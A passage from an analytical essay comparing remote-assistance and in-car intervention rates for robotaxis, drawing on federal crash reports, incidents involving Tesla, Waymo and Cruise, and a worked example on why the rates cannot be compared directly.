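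Latency alone does not explain the slowest crashes well, because a car moving at 0.4 mph travels only about 5 centimetres in 300 ms. The Dallas car was between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and the Austin car was between a utility pole and a dumpster. The operators probably misjudged the clearance, a mistake that the lack of depth in video makes more likely. The stump in the Houston crash was hidden, so a driver in the seat might have hit it too.

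Electrek and Lambert both point out that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, which is unavoidable because the reports include only collisions.

The reports suggest that remote driving is riskier per mile than Tesla's automated driving. According to Motorhead, Tesla had reported 43 robotaxi crashes by November 2026. Remote operators were driving in 12% of them. Remote driving almost certainly accounts for a far smaller share of the miles, because Tesla allows it only as a last resort and at up to 10 mph. However, operators take over in awkward places where the software could not continue, so this doesn't prove that the software would have done better there.

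The count had stayed at five since Lambert's report in October, when the total was 36. In more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Motorhead also found no description of a remote operator driving. That is expected if neither company drives its cars remotely, and it doesn't show whether their remote assistants give good advice.

### What federal crash reports record

These comparisons rely on a 2021 NHTSA order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. The order covers crashes in which a Level 2 driver-assistance system or a Level 3 to 5 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Espeland (2026), in a presentation for NHTSA, counted 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which a Level 4 or 5 system was on during that window.

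The 30-second rule is sensible because without it, a company could leave out any crash in which the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment. But it also means a report can list the system as engaged when a person was driving at the moment of impact. According to Motorhead, Tesla marked the system "verified engaged" in all five of its remote-control crashes.

The same uncertainty affects in-car supervision. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes a crash in which a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. Tesla's report lists its driver-assistance system as engaged, but the details are redacted, so the public can't tell whether the system steered the car across, the driver failed to correct it, or the driver had already taken over.

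NHTSA wants to keep collecting the reports for another three years, with some changes, according to its *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. IIHS, the insurance industry's road safety institute, has asked the agency to record which level of automation was in use immediately before impact, and to separate remote operators who control the vehicle directly from those who only assist it. Some of this information is currently found only in the written descriptions, which is how the first two Tesla cases were discovered.

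NHTSA is also working with companies to correct older reports in which they listed a Level 2 system as an ADS, or the reverse.

Even perfect crash reports would miss many important mistakes in remote assistance, because they leave out those that don't cause a crash. For example, the data include a car bumping a dumpster at 1 mph but not a car illegally passing a bus full of children. Crash counts therefore make mistakes in remote driving much more visible than mistakes in remote advice.

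### Harm while a stopped car waits

A car that stops to wait for help may avoid a collision but still cause harm. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected cases from news reports and public records:

- In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the North Beach area of San Francisco and blocked its narrow streets.
- In 2024 several driverless cars in Austin pulled over during severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.
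- In 2026 a driverless car in Austin blocked an ambulance crew on its way to a shooting that killed three people and put 14 in hospital. First responders had to move the car themselves.

The North Beach cars belonged to Cruise, which blamed a festival for overloading the mobile network. Such a failure is a particular problem for remote operation because it both stops the cars and keeps remote operators from helping. A supervisor in the car could have driven it away without a network connection.

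A police officer needed nearly a minute to disengage a Waymo car's system, apparently at the 2026 shooting. That is a long time at a shooting, but short compared with some of the waits during the San Francisco power cut, when an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

Moving out of the way can also be dangerous. Tandon and colleagues include the 2023 case in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and a Cruise car then ran over her. The Cruise car stopped, but then dragged her underneath it as it tried to pull over to the side of the road. Someone in the driver's seat might well have heard or felt that something was wrong and kept the car still.

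These cases show what can go wrong but not how often, because Tandon and colleagues looked for incidents and did not count stops that caused no problems. In-car supervision avoids most such harm, because the supervisor can usually drive the car out of the way within seconds. The exceptions are when the car has a mechanical failure or the monitor sits in the passenger seat without pedals.

Remote staff can still help after a car has stopped. When a Waymo car hit a student at a street crossing in Santa Monica, California, the car braked and stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, a remote agent in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The student had minor injuries. A person in the car could have made the same call and also got out to help.

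## Whether the two intervention rates can be compared

Remote assistance rates and disengagement rates count different events, so comparing them doesn't show which system drives better. From July to September 2026, Waymo's cars in California made one stop with remote assistance every 206 miles. In the state's last disengagement report, Waymo's test cars, with someone behind the wheel, went 19,234 miles between disengagements, about 93 times as far. The volunteers who track Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) log one critical disengagement every 1,950 miles, about nine times the distance between Waymo's remotely assisted stops. Yet Tesla owners have to watch their system constantly, while Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody in front.

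Few people would accept either conclusion, but the reasoning behind them is common: fewer interventions per mile mean better driving. Anyone who applies it to a remote rate and an in-car rate has to assume that the two kinds of intervention match in five ways:

- *Trigger*: the same problems lead to an intervention in both arrangements.
- *Threshold*: it takes the same amount of doubt to set one off.
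- *Roads*: the cars drive in the same conditions.
- *Need*: each intervention means that the car could not have managed alone.
- *Consequence*: each intervention prevents about the same amount of harm.

These conditions don't have to hold exactly. A small difference in roads causes a small error, and weighting by road type can correct some of it. A difference in what triggers an intervention is a bigger problem, because the two counts then include different events, and adjusting the mileage can't correct for that.

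### Problems the car does not notice

A remote assistant usually steps in because the car has requested help, and the car can do so only for a problem it has recognised. If it fails to detect a chain across the entrance to a car park, it drives into the chain without sending a request, and no remote intervention is recorded. Someone in the driver's seat can brake for the chain whether or not the car has detected it, but will also brake for some chains that the car would have stopped for on its own.

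*Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces the company's accounts of 17 crashes. In seven of them, Tesla's software was driving when the car made contact with a metal chain, a wooden pole, a parked tow truck, a trailer hitch, a dog or, in two cases, a kerb. None of the seven accounts mentions a request for help beforehand. A safety monitor was aboard every time, so in-car supervision also failed to prevent these crashes. However, crash reports leave out every problem that a monitor caught, so they can't show how often monitors succeeded.

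The car isn't the only source of requests for remote help, which could be used to defend the comparison. Tesla's passengers can also call for help, according to Steakley, and in both of the early Austin crashes with a remote driver, the safety monitor made the request, Electrek reported. But people aboard mostly call for remote help when a car is stuck. A passenger who spots a chain two seconds before the car reaches it has no time to explain this to an operator.

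A better defence is that good engineering reduces both kinds of problem. Better perception, for example, will probably lead to fewer requests for help and fewer dangers that the car fails to notice, so the two rates should fall together. This is plausible over several years of development but much less reliable from one software release to the next.

### One car, two rates

Suppose a company's software meets 210 problems in every 100,000 miles. It detects 200 of them, such as blocked lanes and confusing cones, and stops or slows down safely, but it misses the other 10. An in-car supervisor catches 9 of those 10, and also takes control 40 times out of caution when nothing is wrong.

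With remote staff only, the car sends 200 requests. With a supervisor aboard, the number of interventions depends on who deals with the problems the car noticed. The supervisor may take the wheel each time, or may let the car find a way round or wait until the road clears.

| Arrangement | Interventions in 100,000 miles | Miles per intervention | Problems nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote staff answer all requests | 200 | 500 | 10 |
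| Supervisor aboard; car deals with what it notices | 9 + 40 = 49 | 2,041 | 1 |
| Supervisor aboard and handles everything | 200 + 9 + 40 = 249 | 402 | 1 |

All three rows have the same software, roads and problems. The in-car rate looks either four times better or 20% worse than the remote rate, depending only on what the supervisor is instructed to do.

The rates can also move in opposite directions. Suppose an update makes the car overconfident, and it drives on through 100 of the 200 problems it used to recognise. Requests fall to 100, and the remote rate improves to one per 1,000 miles. The car now misses 110 problems. A supervisor who still catches 90% of them and leaves the rest of the work to the car takes over 99 + 40 = 139 times, or once every 719 miles. The remote rate is twice as good, but the in-car rate is nearly three times worse. In the service without a supervisor, the number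 of uncaught problems has risen from 10 to 110.

Conversely, a good update can make the remote rate worse. If the car learns to detect all 10 of the problems it used to miss, it sends 210 requests, and the remote rate rises from one per 500 miles to one per 476. A supervisor would now take over only the 40 times when nothing was wrong, or once every 2,500 miles. A manager who judged the engineers by the remote rate would mistake the release that made the cars safest for a decline in performance.

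The example of the invented car assumes that every unnoticed problem ends in a crash, although other drivers can brake and pedestrians can step back. It also assumes a supervisor who never tires and never makes matters worse. Neither simplification affects the main result, which requires only that the car miss some problems.

### Thresholds and roads

Engineers set the threshold for requesting remote help in software, so it is the same across a fleet and can change overnight, whereas a supervisor's threshold for taking over depends on instructions, experience and temperament. In the example, a supervisor who takes over 80 times out of caution instead of 40 changes the in-car rate from one takeover per 2,041 miles to one per 1,124. One who does so 20 times changes it to one per 3,448. The rate therefore varies about threefold between supervisors even though the car drives the same way.

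This difference is easier to correct than the difference in triggers. A company can replay takeovers in a simulator and exclude the unnecessary ones, and it can separate the requests that a person had to answer from those that the car resolved alone. But the criteria still differ, because a takeover counts if the car would otherwise have crashed or broken a rule, whereas a request counts if the car needed a person's help to get moving again.

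The roads tend to differ because companies put supervisors where they trust the software least. When Tesla extended its Austin service to highways in September 2025, it said monitors would sit in the driver's seat only on trips with highway driving, which it called a "self-imposed cautious first step", according to ArenaEV. A high takeover rate may therefore mean only that the company put its supervisors on the hardest roads, just as a drug given to the sickest patients can appear to make people ill.

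Weighting by road type adjusts for recorded differences, such as highway or city. It can't adjust for a company's reasons for using a supervisor on one street and not on the next unless those reasons are also recorded.

### What each intervention was for

An intervention doesn't prove that the car needed it. Waymo's cars request context even when they could proceed without it, and a test driver may brake for a cyclist the car was already slowing down for. Both counts therefore overstate how often the cars needed help, and there is no reason to expect them to overstate it by the same factor.

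Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, has made the best case for counting remote interventions anyway. According to Futurism, she argues that if people knew how often assistants interact with the cars, they would see how far away truly autonomous vehicles are. She is right that such help shows dependence on people, since a service whose cars can't get past a badly parked van without it needs staff to keep running, even if the van never put anyone in danger. But this doesn't justify comparing a count of such help with a takeover rate, because a supervisor's takeovers also reflect how often the car was about to do harm while driving as if nothing were wrong.

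The possible consequences of a missed intervention also differ. Interiano wrote that Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers a request, for example by pulling off the freeway. If such a system works as designed, an unanswered request causes a delay, whereas a pedestrian may die if an in-car supervisor fails to act when the car is heading toward them.

The contrast is less sharp in practice. A stopped car can also cause harm, as the San Francisco power cut showed, and some takeovers prevent nothing worse than a missed turning. Because the harm varies so widely within each kind of intervention, an average across events is a poor measure of safety. Rating the severity of each event would help more than arguing about which kind is worse on average.

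### An in-car rate in a remote calculation

The two rates are easy to mix up because sources use "disengagement" for different events. California used it for the end of automated driving in a test car. Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, use it for the problems that remote operators resolve. Hans and Adamy use it for a safety driver overriding a remote driver, with no automated driving involved.

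In *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, Goodall (2024) used an in-car intervention rate to estimate how many remote operators there would be if automated systems did all the driving in the United States. Goodall needed the estimate to study how a government might keep automated cars off the roads in an emergency, for example by altering digital maps, and whether remote drivers could get them moving again.

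Goodall repeated an estimate from an earlier paper, which works as follows:

1. American vehicles drive for 101 billion hours a year, so about 12 million are on the road at an average moment.
2. Each needs help once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018.
3. Each case takes five minutes.
4. The Erlang C formula then gives the number of operators.

The calculation gave 19,072 operators working in shifts. Goodall compared this with the 147,000 vehicles on the road in Boston at any moment and concluded that the country would not have enough remote drivers to move them all.

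The second step treats a test driver's takeover as a call for remote help. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), a queueing study, also does this, using 11,154.3 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 5,204.9 for Cruise to estimate how often requests would reach a teleoperation centre. The Waymo figures in the two papers probably come from the same report, since 11,154 miles in 397 hours gives a plausible average speed of 28 mph.

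Remote help turned out to be far more common than once per 11,154 miles. Waymo's recent rate in California was one stop every 206 miles, which is 54 times as high. If everything else stayed the same, 54 times as many requests would require about a million operators. If each request took 30 seconds instead of five minutes, roughly 100,000 would be enough.

Cruise's figures give an even larger total. Goodall's assumptions imply that a car is assisted for about 0.02% of its driving time. Cruise said in 2023 that its cars were assisted 2–4% of the time in complex urban environments, 95 to 190 times as much. At that rate the country would need 1.8 to 3.6 million operators. This is surely too high, since much of the country's driving is on highways and rural roads, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the rate chosen.

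Two points are in Goodall's favour. First, the operators in the article take full control of a car, and a test driver's takeover resembles that more closely than a click to confirm which lane is open does. Second, cars may need help very rarely by the time automated systems do all of America's driving, so 19,072 could turn out to be about right, though test drivers' takeovers in 2018 are not evidence that it will.

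The conclusion about Boston is also less certain than it seems. With 100,000 operators, the country would still have too few to move every car in the city. With a million or more, it might have enough in total, but many would be off duty and a government could block the wireless links they need.

### Tesla's Austin service, seat by seat

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin has gone through several kinds of supervision in little more than a year. If Tesla had published an intervention rate throughout, the rate would have measured something different each time the supervisors moved.

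When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in June 2025, a safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat ready to intervene, according to ABC News' *How is Tesla's robotaxi rollout going?* (2025). EVwire, an electric vehicle news site, reported that on one early ride a delivery van suddenly stopped and reversed, the robotaxi seemed not to detect this, and the monitor pressed a "stop in lane" button. Tesla could have counted these stops. The count would have included cases where the car missed a danger, as a count of a test driver's takeovers does, but only those where stopping the car could help.

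The same EVwire list includes a robotaxi that drove into an oncoming lane and then corrected itself. A person behind the wheel would very likely have steered out of that lane and recorded a takeover. A monitor in the passenger seat can't steer, and stopping in an oncoming lane could have made things worse, so the same mistake might count as an intervention only when the supervisor is in the driver's seat.

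The public saw riders' videos from Tesla's launch but no intervention counts. NHTSA contacted the company a day after the launch because the videos showed cars behaving erratically, according to Fortune (2025). Such footage can't be used to calculate a rate because riders are less likely to post uneventful trips.

In September 2025 Tesla moved the monitor to the driver's seat as the service expanded onto highways. Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat* suggested that the timing had more to do with regulations. A monitor there could steer and brake, so Tesla could have counted takeovers of the kind California used to collect data on. If Tesla followed its stated policy, though, the takeovers would have come from trips that included highway driving and the button presses from city-only trips. A change in the combined rate could then have been due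 to the monitor's seat, the type of road or the software.

In January 2026, Tesla began offering rides with no monitor aboard in what its head of AI called "a few" of its vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Hurd pointed out that other cars followed these vehicles. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* reported that nobody had officially confirmed the purpose of the following cars, and that the people in them might have been able to intervene.

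A following car could have provided unusually good data if its crew could only watch. They would have seen how the robotaxi's mistakes ended, including those that had no consequences, whereas a takeover always interrupts the mistake. If the crew could stop the robotaxi, they were doing much the same job as a monitor in the passenger seat, but from further away and with a worse view of the road ahead.

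These arrangements overlapped. According to Gizmodo, five days after Tesla's announcement one rider had taken 42 robotaxi rides, all with a supervisor behind the wheel. A single intervention rate for that week would have combined at least two kinds of supervision.

By August 2026, when the fleet appeared to be running unsupervised, human help came mainly from remote stations. Steakley wrote that Tesla has these in Austin and in Palo Alto, California, and that the Palo Alto staff give the Austin service extra redundancy. Tesla could count requests, advice, nudges and remote drives separately. But removing the in-car monitors could have lowered the number of requests even if the cars got stuck just as often, because the monitors had made some of those requests.

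*Tesla Deploys Robotaxis With Nobody In Them. Are They Unsupervised?* pointed out that a company could drive or supervise an empty car remotely over public data networks. Electrek argued that Tesla relies heavily on remote monitoring, citing among other evidence a company photo of the control room that shows steering wheels. The photo is consistent with Tesla's admission that its operators sometimes drive the cars, but it isn't evidence that they watch each trip. Steakley wrote that operators connect only when the software assigns them to a car. If they did watch continuously and could intervene unprompted, their interventions would be much more like an in-car supervisor's, and the main objection to comparing the two rates would be far weaker.

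In September 2026, Tesla added the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals for an ordinary takeover, to its Austin service, according to NDTV Profit's *Tesla Cybercab* (2026). Passengers have a stop button that makes the car pull over when safe and connects them to support staff, and some test cars still carried a monitor, according to IBTimes Australia's *Tesla Starts Paid Cybercab Rides in Austin*. Tesla can count button presses, but a passenger may press the button because they are afraid, feel carsick or notice that the destination is wrong.

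Crashes are the only events that companies had to report at every stage. Motorhead counted 19 Tesla robotaxi crashes with monitors aboard and 24 without, and put the driverless mileage at nearly 2 million miles through September. That is about one driverless crash per 83,000 miles, including crashes that other drivers caused. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, gave a separate count of eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months. Without the mileage for the monitored cars, Motorhead's counts cannot show whether removing the monitors made crashes more common.

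Tesla's own claim is even harder to use. Earlier in 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, told investors that the cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents", according to NDTV Profit. At one crash per 83,000 miles, we would expect four or five crashes over that distance. The early trips may have been easier, the difference may be due to chance, or "notable" may exclude minor collisions.

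### What would make a comparison fair

The two arrangements can be compared if companies classify the underlying problems instead of counting what people did about them. The same problem leaves different traces depending on who was supervising:

| What the car would have done alone | Trace with an in-car supervisor | Trace with remote staff only |
|---|---|---|
| Hit someone or something | A takeover that replay confirms was necessary, or a crash | A crash, or a near miss in the car's log |
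| Broken a traffic law | A takeover, or a violation in the log | A violation in the log |
| Stayed stuck | A takeover from a stationary car | An answer that released the car, a remote move or a field recovery |
| Continued safely after a pause | Usually nothing | A request that the car resolved, or an answer it did not need |
| Continued safely without a pause | A takeover that replay shows was unnecessary | Nothing |

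The top three rows describe failures and grade them by severity. The other two describe caution by the car or the supervisor, and a company should report them separately. In both arrangements, this method finds 10 problems per 100,000 miles that the invented car did not notice. One arrangement has 9 confirmed takeovers and one missed problem, and the other has 10 problems that nobody caught. The totals should match because the software is the same.

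In practice, the near misses would be hard to find. A supervisor's takeover marks the moment for the engineers. With nobody aboard, the engineers have to search the logs for hard braking, swerves by other drivers and illegal manoeuvres. If they search with the same software that failed to detect a problem during the drive, it may miss the problem again.

The most convincing evidence would come from using both kinds of supervision in one fleet. A company could run the same software release on the same streets at the same hours, put supervisors in some cars at random, and leave the rest to remote staff. Random assignment would prevent the company from sending its supervisors to the hardest places. The experiment would expose the public to any mistakes made by the cars without supervisors aboard, so it is acceptable only for cars that are already fit to drive with nobody in them.

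A safer version keeps a supervisor in every car while the remote service runs as normal. Supervisors leave a safely stopped car to the remote staff and take over only to prevent harm, so both kinds of intervention can be counted on the same trip. They could also press a button whenever they spot a problem, before they know whether the car has sent a request for remote help.

With the button, the company could estimate how many problems both the car and the supervisors miss. Suppose supervisors flag 180 of the 200 problems that the car noticed, or 90%. If they also catch 9 problems that the car did not notice, there were probably 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10 such problems, so both missed one. Ecologists use the same logic to estimate how many fish are in a lake from the share of marked fish in a second catch. The estimate will be too low if the problems that the car misses also tend to be harder for people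 to notice, as a thin chain in poor light might be.

Such a trial need not take long. If 10 problems went unnoticed per 100,000 miles, measuring that rate to within 20% would take about 96 unnoticed problems, or 960,000 miles of driving. Waymo's test cars in California took between three and four months to drive that far in 2025. Measuring the crash rate would take more driving because crashes are rarer.

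This method can't be used for some vehicles. Zoox's robotaxi has no human controls, so the company relied on simulation and data analysis before launch instead of millions of supervised miles, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*. The disengagements Zoox reports in California presumably come from other test vehicles, which at most share the robotaxi's software. For the robotaxi, Zoox adds up the risks from software, hardware and operations and compares the total with US crash data, adjusted for the roads and conditions it drives in. This approach doesn't use intervention rates, but outsiders then have to judge the company's model of risk.

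Until someone runs a trial with both kinds of supervision, companies could at least report crashes and stoppages alongside interventions. The hypothetical car's overconfident update would then be obvious, because requests would halve while crashes and violations rose.

### Following one company over time

Even a rough rate can be useful for tracking one company over time, provided the count is off by the same factor each year. If a company always counts twice as many interventions as its cars needed, a fall in its count from 400 to 200 still means the true number halved.

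A company's engineers can learn a lot from intervention rates that would mislead an outsider, because the engineers know when the definitions changed and which streets are new. This is the best argument against dismissing the rates as meaningless. Wempe wrote that paths reviewed by Motional's agents can become training data for its cars, to reduce the cars' need for help. If the same type of request became less frequent on the same streets, that would be reasonable evidence that the training was working.

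Outsiders could follow the trend too if companies reported every change in how readily the cars send requests. When a company changes a definition, it could count events under both the old and new definitions for a few months, so readers could see how much of any jump came from the new definition.

The method stops working when the supervisor leaves the car, because the takeover series ends and no other measure continues it. At that point, a company should start a new series but keep counting crashes and stranded cars the same way as before.
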